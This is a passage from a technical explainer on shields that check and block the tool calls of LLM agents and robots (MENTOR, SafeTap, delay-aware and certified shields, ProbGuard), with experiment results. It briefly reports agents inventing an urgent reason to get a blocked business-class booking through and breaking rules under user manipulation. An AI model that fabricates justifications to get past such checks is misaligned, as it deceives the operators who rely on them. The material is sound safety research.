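In every case, the agents solved more tasks with the checks, although the differences for the airline, which had only 50 tasks, were not statistically significant. GPT-5 broke the airline's rules less often than GPT-4o, so newer models may need the checks less in normal use. But when simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62 percent of the runs without checks.

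Hong and colleagues attribute the gains to the error messages. A blocked agent learns which rule its call would have broken and can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a test with a few small handwritten checks. The calls blocked in that test would often have corrupted the database beyond repair. Yu and colleagues report that four such checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 percent.

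The gains depend on whether a blocked agent has another way to complete its task. In the shop tasks with NOMOS, the overall success rate did not improve. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself lead to safely completed tasks, and that no current system reliably achieves both at scale.

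## How is a shield built from a written manual?

A shield needs formal rules, but most organisations have only manuals written for people. MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' system for tool-using agents, builds a shield from such a manual. Language models translate the text into formal rules, a program solves the resulting game, and another language model interprets free text while the agent runs. Mathematical proofs cover only the game-solving step.

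### From sentences to formulas

In the travel example, the user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. Besides the two rules about distance, the company's manual has a third about business class:

- P1: Check the distance before any booking.
- P2: Do not fly on routes under 500 km.
- P3: Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

The first two become LTL formulas, here with shortened names. For a route from x to y, they are

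¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W checked(x, y)

G(short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y))

The operator W means "weak until". The first formula forbids all bookings until the agent checks the distance, and forbids them throughout the run if it never does. The second forbids flights on a route once a check has returned less than 500 km.

A third formula expresses the duty to book:

F(train_ok(x, y) ∨ flight_ok(x, y))

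The ending "ok" means that the tool has confirmed the booking, so a failed attempt doesn't fulfil the duty. If the manual lets the agent drop a duty under some condition, the formula has to include that condition as an alternative. Otherwise the shield would still require the booking when that condition holds.

Each run ends when the agent calls "done", so "eventually" means "before done". This turns part of the duty into a safety rule that forbids the agent from calling "done" while a duty is open.

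P3 concerns the arguments of a call. MENTOR keeps such rules out of the temporal formulas, unlike LTL modulo theories, and writes them as separate constraints:

class = business → business_allowed

The history of the run determines whether "business_allowed" is true. A solver can then check the proposed arguments and look for permitted ones, for instance by keeping the route and changing the class to economy. Each rule also links to its sentence in the manual, which the shield can quote when it blocks a call.

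### Testing the translation

Translating ordinary text into formal statements that a machine can check is called autoformalization. MENTOR divides the work among three language-model agents:

1. The *translator* reads the manual and the list of tools and writes the formal rules.
2. The *evaluator* invents test runs, consisting of tool calls and their results, and labels each as compliant or not.
3. An ordinary program applies the rules to the test runs and reports every disagreement with the labels.
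4. The translator revises the rules or contests a label by citing the manual.
5. The *orchestrator* settles disputes that remain.

Suppose the translator had written the duty so that any booking attempt fulfils it. A test run in which the booking fails and the agent then calls "done" would reveal the mistake, if the evaluator produces such a run. The loop stops when the rules match all the labels or after a fixed number of rounds.

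Anand and colleagues treat agreement as evidence that the translation is right, but not as proof. The evaluator may never test a rule that the translator overlooked, and both may misread the same sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that enforcement can't recover a condition that the formal policy omits, and therefore recommends checking that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the text.

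Other systems address different weaknesses in the translation. *VIGIL* (2026) instructs the language model to answer "Unsupported" when it can't connect a rule to known actions, so that it doesn't invent a formula. *interwhen* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that the checking program matches a generated specification, but a person still has to compare the specification with the original policy.

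MENTOR translates each manual once, so a company can review the rules before using them. A car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) translates its policy at the start of each conversation, which leaves little time for review. One rule requires the assistant to close all windows that are more than 20 percent open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent open, the program derives a duty to close each of the first two, the driver's and the passenger's.

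### What the game adds

Once the rules are ready, a program turns the LTL formulas into a game between the agent and its environment and computes a strategy template. For the travel task, the template marks these calls:

| Situation | Unsafe calls | Calls that make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Distance not yet checked | book train, book flight, done | check distance |
| Distance under 500 km | book flight, done | book train |
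| Distance 500 km or more | done | book train, book flight |
| Booking confirmed | none | done |

The agent may still make calls that are safe but don't advance the task, such as checking the distance again.

In this small example, each unsafe call would break a rule immediately, so a list of rules could block the same calls. The game adds the third column, which shows the agent how to continue. In a manual with traps like the non-refundable reservation, the game would also block calls that make a violation unavoidable later. The experiments don't show how often this lookahead made a difference, because the only parts of MENTOR they vary are its language models.

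### Turning free text into facts

The game works with facts such as "distance under 500 km", but users and many tools supply ordinary text. A language model called the *labeller* converts this text into such facts.

Before the first tool call, the labeller records the user's request in a fixed form, in this example Toronto, Chicago, business class and no urgent reason. This opens the booking duty and makes "business_allowed" false. After each call that returns free text, the labeller assigns at most one label from a short list. If the tool reports 700 km, the label is "500 km or more".

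The recorded request also protects against invented facts. In the experiments, the booking tool rejected business class with a message that an urgent reason was required, and unshielded agents then often made one up. MENTOR accepts only a reason the user has given. In one run, a shielded agent still invented a reason, and MENTOR blocked the booking.

*Sapien* (2026) similarly gives a language model the narrow task of handling conditions written in natural language. This limits what the model can get wrong, but its errors still reach the checker, which makes the decision. If the labeller records a distance of 450 km as "500 km or more", the checker applies its rules correctly but permits a forbidden flight.

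### Advice in words

MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. The *prompt shield* adds text to the tool results that the agent reads. In the travel example, a run can go like this:

1. The agent tries to book a train. The shield blocks the call, quotes P1 and suggests checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago.
2. The agent tries another booking, and the shield blocks it for the same reason.
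3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km. The shield lets the call through and reminds the agent that the booking is still open.
4. The agent tries to book business class. The shield blocks the call because of P3 and suggests the same flight in economy.
5. The agent books economy, the tool confirms it, and the agent may call "done".

In one set of experiments, agents could make up to 40 calls, but the shield stopped blocking "done" after 25, so an agent could still end a task with an unfulfilled duty.

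### Changed token probabilities

Small models sometimes ignore such advice. The *token shield* therefore also changes the probabilities with which the model picks its next token, a word or part of a word. Let p(τ) be the model's probability for token τ, given everything written so far. The shield changes it to

- 0, if τ is masked,
- p(τ) + η × b(τ), if τ is boosted,
- p(τ), otherwise,

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number η sets the strength of the boost and was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter b(τ) starts at 1 for a call that makes progress and rises by one with each step in which the agent doesn't make that call.

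Suppose the distance is known, and the model would start its next call with "check" with probability 0.8 and "book" with probability 0.2. The boost raises the value for "book" to 0.7, which rescales to a probability of 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47. If the agent checks the distance again, the counter rises to 2, and the probability of "book" becomes 1.2/2, or 0.6.

The shield masks part of a tool's name only if every tool it could lead to is unsafe. Before the distance check, both booking tools are unsafe, so the shield can mask "book". After a result under 500 km, only booking a flight is unsafe, so the shield has to leave "book" available for the train and mask "flight" after it. For arguments, the shield masks a token only if it completes a value known to be unsafe, such as "business".

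The usual check of the finished call is still needed, because the token shield restricts each argument separately and two values that are each permitted may form a forbidden combination. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, and engineers have to adapt it to each model's tool-call format.

Anand and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who has low magnesium. The manual requires the agent to check the food inventory before handing out food. With the prompt shield, the small model Llama 3.1 kept trying to give milk and never checked the inventory. The token shield masked the call for giving food and boosted the one for checking the inventory. The agent then checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

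### How the experiments measured success

The main measure is Pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which proposed such measures for work like customer service, where an agent has to be reliable every time. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimate for k runs is

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With exactly five runs, a task counts as 1 if all of them succeed and as 0 otherwise.

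*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that for a single task with independent runs, Pass^k is the success rate of one run to the power k. When Pass^k is averaged over easy and hard tasks, it can be much higher than the average success rate to the power k. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4 mini without a shield succeeded in 72 percent of single runs. If every task had this success rate, Pass^5 would be about 19 percent, but it was 62 percent because the agent solved many tasks every time and others rarely or never.

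The tasks in the main results came from two benchmarks. One is *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which has its rules both as text for the agent and as program code for the scorer. For example, a bank agent must verify that a transfer doesn't exceed the available balance. A run passes if the agent makes every required check before acting, takes no forbidden action and leaves the database in the correct state. The MENTOR experiments used 51 of the benchmark's 153 bank tasks and 39 of its 130 healthcare tasks.

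The other benchmark, *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same four researchers as MENTOR. They had a language model write a set of checks for a task and a model of the procedure from each part of a manual. A solver then searched for runs of up to 16 calls on which the two disagreed. The language model repaired the conflicts, and the researchers inspected every task that passed. They found no case in which the language model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the procedure model.

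The benchmark includes 285 of the 703 generated tasks. The selection may favour MENTOR, because it keeps tasks whose rules a language model can translate consistently, and MENTOR depends on such translations.

### Large, moderate and uncertain gains

The agents were four open models with up to 27 billion parameters and two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows Pass^5 for some of these agents, with standard errors. The bank and healthcare tasks come from AgentOrca and the others from MANTRA. Anand and colleagues tested the token shield only on the open models.

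| Agent | Tasks | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Bank | 0 ± 0% | 76 ± 6% | 43 ± 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Bank | 37 ± 7% | 80 ± 6% | 63 ± 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Bank | 82 ± 5% | 90 ± 4% | 84 ± 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Healthcare | 0 ± 0% | 85 ± 6% | 59 ± 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Operations | 62 ± 7% | 77 ± 6% | not tested |
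| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34 ± 7% | 61 ± 7% | not tested |
| Haiku 4.5 | Operations | 64 ± 7% | 72 ± 7% | not tested |
| Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23 ± 6% | 26 ± 6% | not tested |

MENTOR's gains were largest on the independent benchmark, so its success doesn't depend only on tasks its own authors wrote. The gains were also largest for the weakest agents. The share of bank tasks that Llama 3.1 solved in all five runs rose from zero without the shield to 76 percent with its advice. GPT-5.4 mini improved moderately on operations, and Haiku 4.5's improvement on retail was well within the margin of error. The experiments included no large frontier model as an agent, so they don't show how much one would gain.

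For most agents, the prompt shield, which gives advice in words, worked better than the token shield, which changes token probabilities. Llama 3.1 on MANTRA was the clearest exception. With the same labeller, its Pass^5 on the four sets of tasks was between 9 and 36 percent with the prompt shield and between 30 and 57 percent with the token shield.

The shield can also keep an agent from solving tasks it would sometimes solve on its own. MANTRA includes tasks based on the doctor's job in the video game Sneaky Sasquatch. On these, MENTOR raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solved in all five runs (Pass^5) from 49 to 63 percent, but lowered the share it solved in at least one run from 95 to 86 percent.

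A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, had a faulty scorer that ignored the arguments of tool calls. On a patient-registration task, unshielded Qwen3 had entered data that contradicted earlier lookups in 68 percent of the runs scored as successful. Anand and colleagues therefore left this benchmark out of their main results.

### Comparison with other guards

The tests on MANTRA compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and a third guard, Progent. AgentSpec used rules written by MENTOR's translation loop, and it used fixed text patterns instead of a labeller. In Progent, a language model writes rules for the arguments of calls and may revise them during the run. The table gives the share of single runs that succeeded, with standard errors of 5 to 7 points.

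| Guard | Operations: Llama 3.1 | Operations: Qwen3.6 | Airline: Qwen3 | Airline: Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 72% | 46% | 63% |
| AgentSpec | 34% | 84% | 51% | 60% |
| Progent | 27% | 75% | 45% | 55% |
| DynaGuard | 20% | 51% | 37% | 39% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 61% | 79% | 75% | 67% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 58% | 74% | 70% | 63% |

One of the two versions of MENTOR had the highest success rate in 14 of the 16 combinations of open model and task set. AgentSpec was slightly ahead in the other two, which were Qwen3.6 on operations and on retail.

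The advice seems to explain much of the difference. In one task, the user wanted a business-class flight that the manual didn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and 5 runs ended without any flight. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated each as needing the user's confirmation. The MANTRA experiments with unshielded agents also suggest that reminders are useful, since 76 percent of the failed checks involved a call the agent should have made but didn't.

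MENTOR's prompt shield added little delay. On operations tasks, Llama 3.1 took 0.59 seconds per proposed call without a shield, 0.73 with the prompt shield and 2.26 with the token shield. With Progent, it took about 31 seconds. The token shield could also make agents propose many more calls. For Qwen3 on airline tasks, the average number of proposed calls rose from 3.1 to 14.2.

### What is proved, and what rests on language models

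| Step | Who or what does it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the manual | Language models | Agreement with test runs that a language model also wrote |
| Solve the game and mark calls | Algorithm | A proof, assuming the formal rules and the game are right |
| Label requests and results | Language model | Experiments |
| Check a finished call | Ordinary program and solver | The same input always gives the same verdict |
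| Choose useful calls | The agent's language model | Experiments |

The proof that duties get fulfilled applies to Anand and colleagues' earlier shield for robots, not to MENTOR as a whole. MENTOR's token formula lacks the earlier shield's threshold, which eventually forces the robot to make progress, and it allows "done" after enough calls even if a duty is still open. The template also covers only tools, not their arguments, so it can mark a tool as useful when the separate constraints forbid every argument the tool could take.

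Anand and colleagues tested how much the translation matters by having several models write the rules. In the operations domain, Qwen3 reached a Pass^3 of 64 percent with rules by Claude Opus 5 and 68 percent with rules by GPT-5.5. It reached only 34 percent with rules by either of the weaker translators, Claude Sonnet and the open model Qwen3.8. In retail, however, Qwen3 did slightly better with Sonnet's rules (46 percent) than with Opus 5's (39 percent).

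The labeller had an even larger effect on the video-game tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, Pass^3 was 80 percent for the agent Qwen3 and 79 percent for Gemma 4. With any of five open models that had no special training, it was between 2 and 9 percent. Without a shield, the agents' Pass^5 was 33 and 23 percent, and Pass^3 can't be lower than Pass^5 for the same runs, so a shield with a poor labeller was much worse than none. On the retail tasks, the labeller made little difference.

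Training helped a small open model do the labelling. Anand and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on labels from GPT-4.1, leaving out the family of tasks they then tested it on. The trained model labelled about as well as GPT-4.1 on most tasks, but on the video-game tasks Gemma 4's Pass^5 was 58 percent with the trained labeller and 79 percent with GPT-4.1. This comparison matters for claims that MENTOR lifts small open models above commercial ones, because those small models used GPT-4.1 as their labeller in the main experiments.

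### SafeTap: commands for a walking robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) uses language models but keeps them out of the safety decision. A person gives a simulated four-legged robot a command in everyday language, such as "Trot slowly and turn left". A language model translates the command into a bit-vector, a fixed-length row of binary digits. Its 17 digits specify which feet touch the ground now and next, the gait, one of 16 speed levels, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. Another 20 digits describe the terrain, slope, nearby obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances.

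The designers write the safety rules directly in LTL with statements about these digits, for example

G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3).

An algorithm can always decide whether a shield exists, because there are finitely many bit-vectors. A program computes the shield in advance from a game in which the environment may choose any sensor values the specification allows. The resulting shield is post-posed, meaning it checks each action after it is chosen and replaces unsafe ones. If someone says "Gallop forward quickly" on slippery ground, the shield might choose a moderate trot instead.

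Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates commands, explains the shield's corrections and can replace the person as planner. A bad translation may make the robot do something the person didn't want, but can't make it break a formal rule. In MENTOR, by contrast, language models also write the rules and supply facts about the current situation.

Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four kinds of robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. They counted violations of the safety rules:

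| Source of commands | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

The theory predicts the zeros, since the shield enforces the same kind of rules used to measure violations. The last row shows that explanations led the planner to propose fewer unsafe actions. In longer runs, the explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals by about 59 percent.

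With the shield, the robot also committed no violations when given odd commands such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", compared with 123 without it. But its average speed level fell from 10.95 to 7.08. The shield's intervention rate was about 7 percent. If that means 7 percent of all steps, the shield changed roughly 11,000 actions in scenarios where the unshielded robot committed 123 violations. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't explain this gap. They also report instability events for the unshielded robot but not for the shielded one, so it isn't clear how much physical stability improved.

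The shield needed about 0.1 milliseconds of the 20 available for each step. Translating a command reportedly took under 4 milliseconds, far less than a large language model usually needs, so the speed of the whole system still needs confirmation. All the experiments were in simulation. A real robot's sensors are noisy, and the digits that describe the ground may not match the actual ground.

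## What is guaranteed when the model of the world is incomplete?

A shield from a safety game guarantees safety only while the environment behaves as the shield's model allows. In practice the model is rarely complete. The shield's observations may arrive late or cover only part of the situation, and the designer may not know how likely a tool is to fail. Researchers have found ways to keep a guarantee in each of these cases by making further assumptions. Other methods give up the guarantee and rely on predictions that are usually right.

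### What the original theorem promises

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation of the rules in every environment that fits the model. They also prove that any other shield with this guarantee blocks at least as much.

The second claim holds because every response the model allows could have a positive probability in the real environment. In that case, an agent that took a blocked action would risk a violation whatever it did afterward.

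Neither claim covers an environment outside the model. Suppose the water tank's pump can deliver 3 litres per second, but the model allows at most 2. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. If nobody draws water, the level rises to 96, then 99, then 102 litres. The first reading already contradicts the model, which allows at most 95. But by then the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, so the agent must either break that rule or let the tank overflow.

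Once the environment departs from the model, the shield stops blocking actions, because the game counts the departure as a win for the system. A designer who wants protection after that has to add it separately, for example by having the reading that contradicts the model trigger an alarm or a simple emergency program.

### Seeing only part of the situation

An agent may be unable to observe something that matters for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a light switch that is safe to use unless gas is leaking. The paper's shield keeps a list, called the *belief support*, of all states the environment could be in. After each action and observation, a program replaces the list with every state that could have followed from a state on the old list and that fits the new observation. This requires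 knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

The shield allows an action only if every list of possible states that can result from it is winning. A list can be losing even if each state on it is winning. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms that look the same and has to leave through the left or the right door. In one room the left door leads to a pit, and in the other the right door does. The robot could leave safely if it knew which room it was in, but neither door is safe in both rooms.

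The drawback is the number of lists, which exceeds a million for an environment with 20 states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* keeps the computation manageable by using smaller shields that limit the length of the lists.

Carr and colleagues also show which errors in the model still allow a guarantee. If the rules only forbid certain states, the shield is still safe when the model contains transitions that the real environment lacks. If the model omits a real transition, safety generally cannot be guaranteed. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions, because the only path to the goal might rely on an invented one. In their experiments, giving the learner the list of states it might be in, without the shield, did not make it safe, because the list does not show which actions lead to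 trouble later.

### Acting on old observations

Sensors, networks and computers introduce delays, so a shield often has to evaluate an action using an outdated observation. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build shields that remain safe if observations arrive at most d steps late. Such a shield can use the last known state and the actions taken since to compute every state the environment may be in now.

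Suppose each reading of the water tank's level arrives one second late. If the valve has been open for more than three seconds, the level may have risen by 2 litres since the reading was taken, so the shield lets the valve stay open only up to a reading of 95 litres, instead of 97 without the delay. If the valve has been closed for more than three seconds, the tank may have lost a litre, so the valve may stay closed only at readings of 3 litres or more, instead of 2. The shield has to remember the last valve setting, because after a reading of 96 the tank may hold 95 or 96 litres if the valve was closed, but up to 98 if it was open.

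Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes the general algorithm, which goes back to Chen and colleagues:

1. Solve the ordinary safety game, with no delay.
2. For a delay of one step, take each known state and each action that may have followed it. Collect all the states to which the action could have led, and allow only what the first solution allows in every one of them.
3. Remove the states from which the system can no longer win, since a longer delay cannot make them winning again.
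4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, each time using the solution for the previous delay, until the delay is d.

A game with a delay of d steps is equivalent to a larger game without delay, whose states also record the last d actions. Cano Córdoba uses this to prove that a shield with minimal interference still exists. Interference is minimal only among agents and shields that receive the same late observations. The larger game can have |S| × |A|^d states, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the original game, so the computation can grow exponentially with the delay. Removing lost states early keeps the computation much smaller in practice.

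Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA and in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. For the grid world, the table shows the average number of treasures collected and interventions in 2,000 steps. For CARLA, it shows the time needed to compute a shield that protects pedestrians at a crosswalk. One step in CARLA is half a second.

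| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions | Time to compute the crosswalk shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 0.8 s |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 | 9 s |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 | 34 s |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 | 119 s |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected about a third fewer treasures because it had to stay farther from the child's last known position. In CARLA, the shielded car braked earlier as the delay grew. It often released the brake soon afterward, when newer observations ruled out the worst case.

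The car had no collisions in any test, but the shield for the crosswalk sometimes reached a state in which it had no safe action. The theory rules this out within the model, but it happened in the tests because the model divides positions and speeds into steps. This occurred even though the model overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking power as a precaution. The guarantee also requires observations to arrive within the delay limit d, since a later observation puts the car outside the model.

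### Learning the probabilities from data

A designer who has to accept a small risk needs probabilities to calculate it. Experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) show that shields can exceed the accepted risk when the designer estimates these probabilities from past runs and treats the estimates as exact.

Some methods use data to compute, for each state and action, a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. A Markov decision process (MDP) with such sets is called a *robust MDP*. It resembles a game in which an opponent picks the worst probabilities from each set. The resulting guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that it holds unless the data are unusually misleading, and the designer chooses how small the chance of that should be.

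Within the robust MDP, their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. This seems to conflict with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can do both when a rule tolerates some risk. The difference is that the agent now has to divide up its risk in advance. It carries a risk budget y. With each action, it also chooses a budget v(s′) for every possible next state s′, and the shield requires that

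worst-case average of v(s′) ≤ y.

In the earlier example with the coin and a limit of 0.5, to take the fatal action only after heads, the agent must set v(heads) = 1 and v(tails) = 0 before the coin lands. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts these values. If the coin lands tails, the agent has no budget left and the shield blocks the fatal action.

### What Baheri and Wei assume

Baheri and Wei (2026) apply the same idea to agents that call tools. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw a planned number of samples for each state and action from a simulator. Baheri and Wei use ordinary logs, in which the agent decided what to do and may have tried some calls thousands of times and others never. As described earlier, they reduce a transcript to a few predicates, such as "has write access", and these form the state of the environment. Their guarantee depends on five assumptions:

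- The predicates capture everything relevant. Given their current values and the next call, nothing else in the transcript changes the probabilities of what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- The agent can always stop safely by handing control to a human.
- The tools respond in the same way to every agent.
- For each state and call, the designer has a complete list of the states that may follow, though not their probabilities.

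The first assumption is the most demanding. If deleting a file is harmless only when a backup exists, and no predicate records backups, the logs mix deletions that have very different risks. The average risk estimated from them may be far too low for a file with no backup. The last assumption requires the designer to think of every possible outcome. Listing extra outcomes is safe, but leaving one out breaks the guarantee.

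### From counts to confidence sets

For each state s and call a, Baheri and Wei count how often each next state followed in the logs. Before looking at the logs, they fix a number n₀ of observations for each pair, and they use only the first n₀. This prevents a bias that arises when the number of observations depends on the outcomes. For example, if an agent repeats a call until it succeeds, the last observation is always a success.

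The confidence set for a pair contains every probability distribution over the listed next states whose distance from the observed frequencies is at most

β = √( (2/n₀) × ln( (2^k − 2) × R / δ ) ).

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs to estimate, and δ is the probability of at least one set excluding the true distribution that the designer is willing to accept. If the logs contain fewer than n₀ observations of a pair, its set contains every distribution over the listed states.

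Suppose there are 96 pairs with two possible outcomes each, δ is 0.05, and a call has failed in 12 percent of 4,000 observations. Then β is about 0.064. Raising the probability of one outcome lowers the other by the same amount, so the failure probability may be higher than observed by up to half of β. The calculation has to allow for a failure probability of 15.2 percent. With only 100 observations and the same failure rate, it has to allow for 32.3 percent.

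### The worst model and the worst agent

The recursion given earlier for a known environment assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous call the shield permits. Baheri and Wei add a second maximum, over the probabilities the data cannot rule out:

V̄_k(s) = max over permitted calls a of [ max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) V̄_{k−1}(s′) ].

Here C(s, a) is the confidence set and the sum runs over the next states s′. The recursion starts with V̄₀, which is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. The inner maximum is easy to compute by moving as much probability as β allows from the least dangerous next states to the most dangerous one.

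By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, V̄_k(s) is an upper bound on the true risk within k calls. This holds for every state s, every k up to the task length T and every agent behind the shield. When this bound holds and V̄_T is at most 5 percent in the starting state, no agent behind the shield has a risk above 5 percent over the task.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence set contains the true probabilities. The inner maximum is then at least the value under the true probabilities, and by induction so is V̄_k. Whether the sets contain the true probabilities depends only on the logs, so the bound holds for all shields at once. A designer can therefore use the same logs to choose a shield and to certify it.

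### Choosing what to forbid

A shield that forbids everything except stopping always meets the limit, but it is useless. Finding the best set of calls to forbid would require comparing a huge number of combinations, so Baheri and Wei use a greedy search:

1. Permit every call in every state.
2. Compute the risk V̄_T from the start. If it is within the limit, stop.
3. In each state that matters for this risk, find the most dangerous permitted call, and compute how far the total risk would fall if the shield forbade it.
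4. If forbidding one of these calls would meet the limit, choose the one that lowers the risk least. Otherwise choose the one with the largest reduction relative to its cost.
5. Prefer a choice that still leaves a way to complete the task. Then return to step 2.

The search penalizes forbidding a call according to how often a reference agent uses it when working toward the goal, so it first forbids dangerous calls that the task doesn't need. It always finds a shield within the limit because it can keep forbidding calls until the agent can only stop, but that shield may forbid more than the best possible one.

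### How well the certificates held

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 by 7 grid with a forbidden block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. Without a shield, the most dangerous agent entered the block almost every time. Given 12,000 recorded episodes and a risk limit of 10 percent, the program built a shield with a certified risk of 7.2 percent. The true worst-case risk was 0.9 percent. They repeated the process with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time.

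Discarding surplus observations made this shield forbid 50.5 percent of state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5 percent if the program could have used all the data.

The second test used the simulated file system. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent that never took either of the two harmful routes. Here the search used a simpler version of the algorithm. The table compares the result with four other shields built from the same logs:

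| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield failed because the harm never appeared in the logs, so the shield estimated the probability of harm as zero. The count threshold was safe but forbade 77 of the 96 pairs. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade about 4, because it blocks an unfamiliar call only if one of the listed outcomes could lead to harm. The careful agent succeeded in 99 percent of episodes with every shield because it never needed the forbidden calls.

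The method can thus protect against harm that never appears in the logs, but only if the designer anticipated it. In this test, Baheri and Wei chose the predicates that define the harm and listed the dangerous outcomes as possible.

With this shield, the seven agents described earlier did no harm in 1,050 episodes. At 95 percent confidence, each agent's risk of doing harm in an episode is below 2 percent, and their average risk is below 0.29 percent. The higher success rate of the model with 3 billion parameters depended on letting it try again after a refusal. If the shield had ended the episode at the first forbidden call, the model could not have gone back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

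The evidence is still limited because the experiments used only three small language models and two environments that Baheri and Wei designed themselves. A real company's software would need many more predicates, and each additional one can double the number of states that the logs must cover.

### A test for missing predicates

If the predicates capture everything relevant, the previous state should not affect what happens next once the current state and call are fixed. Baheri and Wei check this in the logs. For each state-call pair with enough data, they test whether what happened next varied with the previous state by more than chance would explain.

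With the full list of predicates, the test found no such differences in any of the 15 pairs it could examine in the file system. Without the predicate that records confirmation, it found them in 4 of 7 pairs. An agent that has just obtained confirmation and one that has not can then appear to be in the same state, although the same call has different consequences.

Finding no missing predicate doesn't prove that the list is complete. The test covers only situations that occur often enough in the logs, and it misses anything that depends on events further back. Looking further back leaves less data for each comparison. When Baheri and Wei compared previous calls as well as previous states, the test detected the missing predicate in only 2 of 7 pairs. A designer who adds a predicate because of the test needs new logs for the certificate, because the theorem assumes that the states were fixed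 before anyone looked at the data.

Baheri and Wei can allow for small gaps in the predicates. If the parts of the transcript that the predicates leave out can shift the probabilities by a distance of at most η, the certified risk rises by at most Tη/2, where T is the maximum number of calls in an episode. In the file system, where T is 10 and the risk limit is 5 percent, an η of just 0.01 could use up the whole limit.

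### Predicting violations from past behaviour

ProbGuard, by Wang and Wei and their co-authors, also reduces runs to predicates and learns probabilities from them, but it offers a weaker assurance. It learns a *Markov chain*, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another without separating the agent's choices from the environment's responses. If the recorded runs contain n_i moves out of state i, and n_ij of them lead to state j, the estimated probability is

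(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where k_i is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting probability zero merely because it has not occurred yet. If the agent has stayed in a state in all 30 recorded cases and three moves are possible, each of the two unseen moves gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3 percent.

When the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the reason for the prediction, but the agent remains free to ignore it. The table shows the results for household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

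| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented most of the harm but also most of the work. The warning allowed far more of the work, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

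In the driving tests, ProbGuard warned of all seven violations. At a threshold of 0.3, which raised no false alarms, three of the warnings came less than a second before the violation, leaving little time to react. At 0.7, most warnings came much earlier, but every safe drive also set off an alarm.

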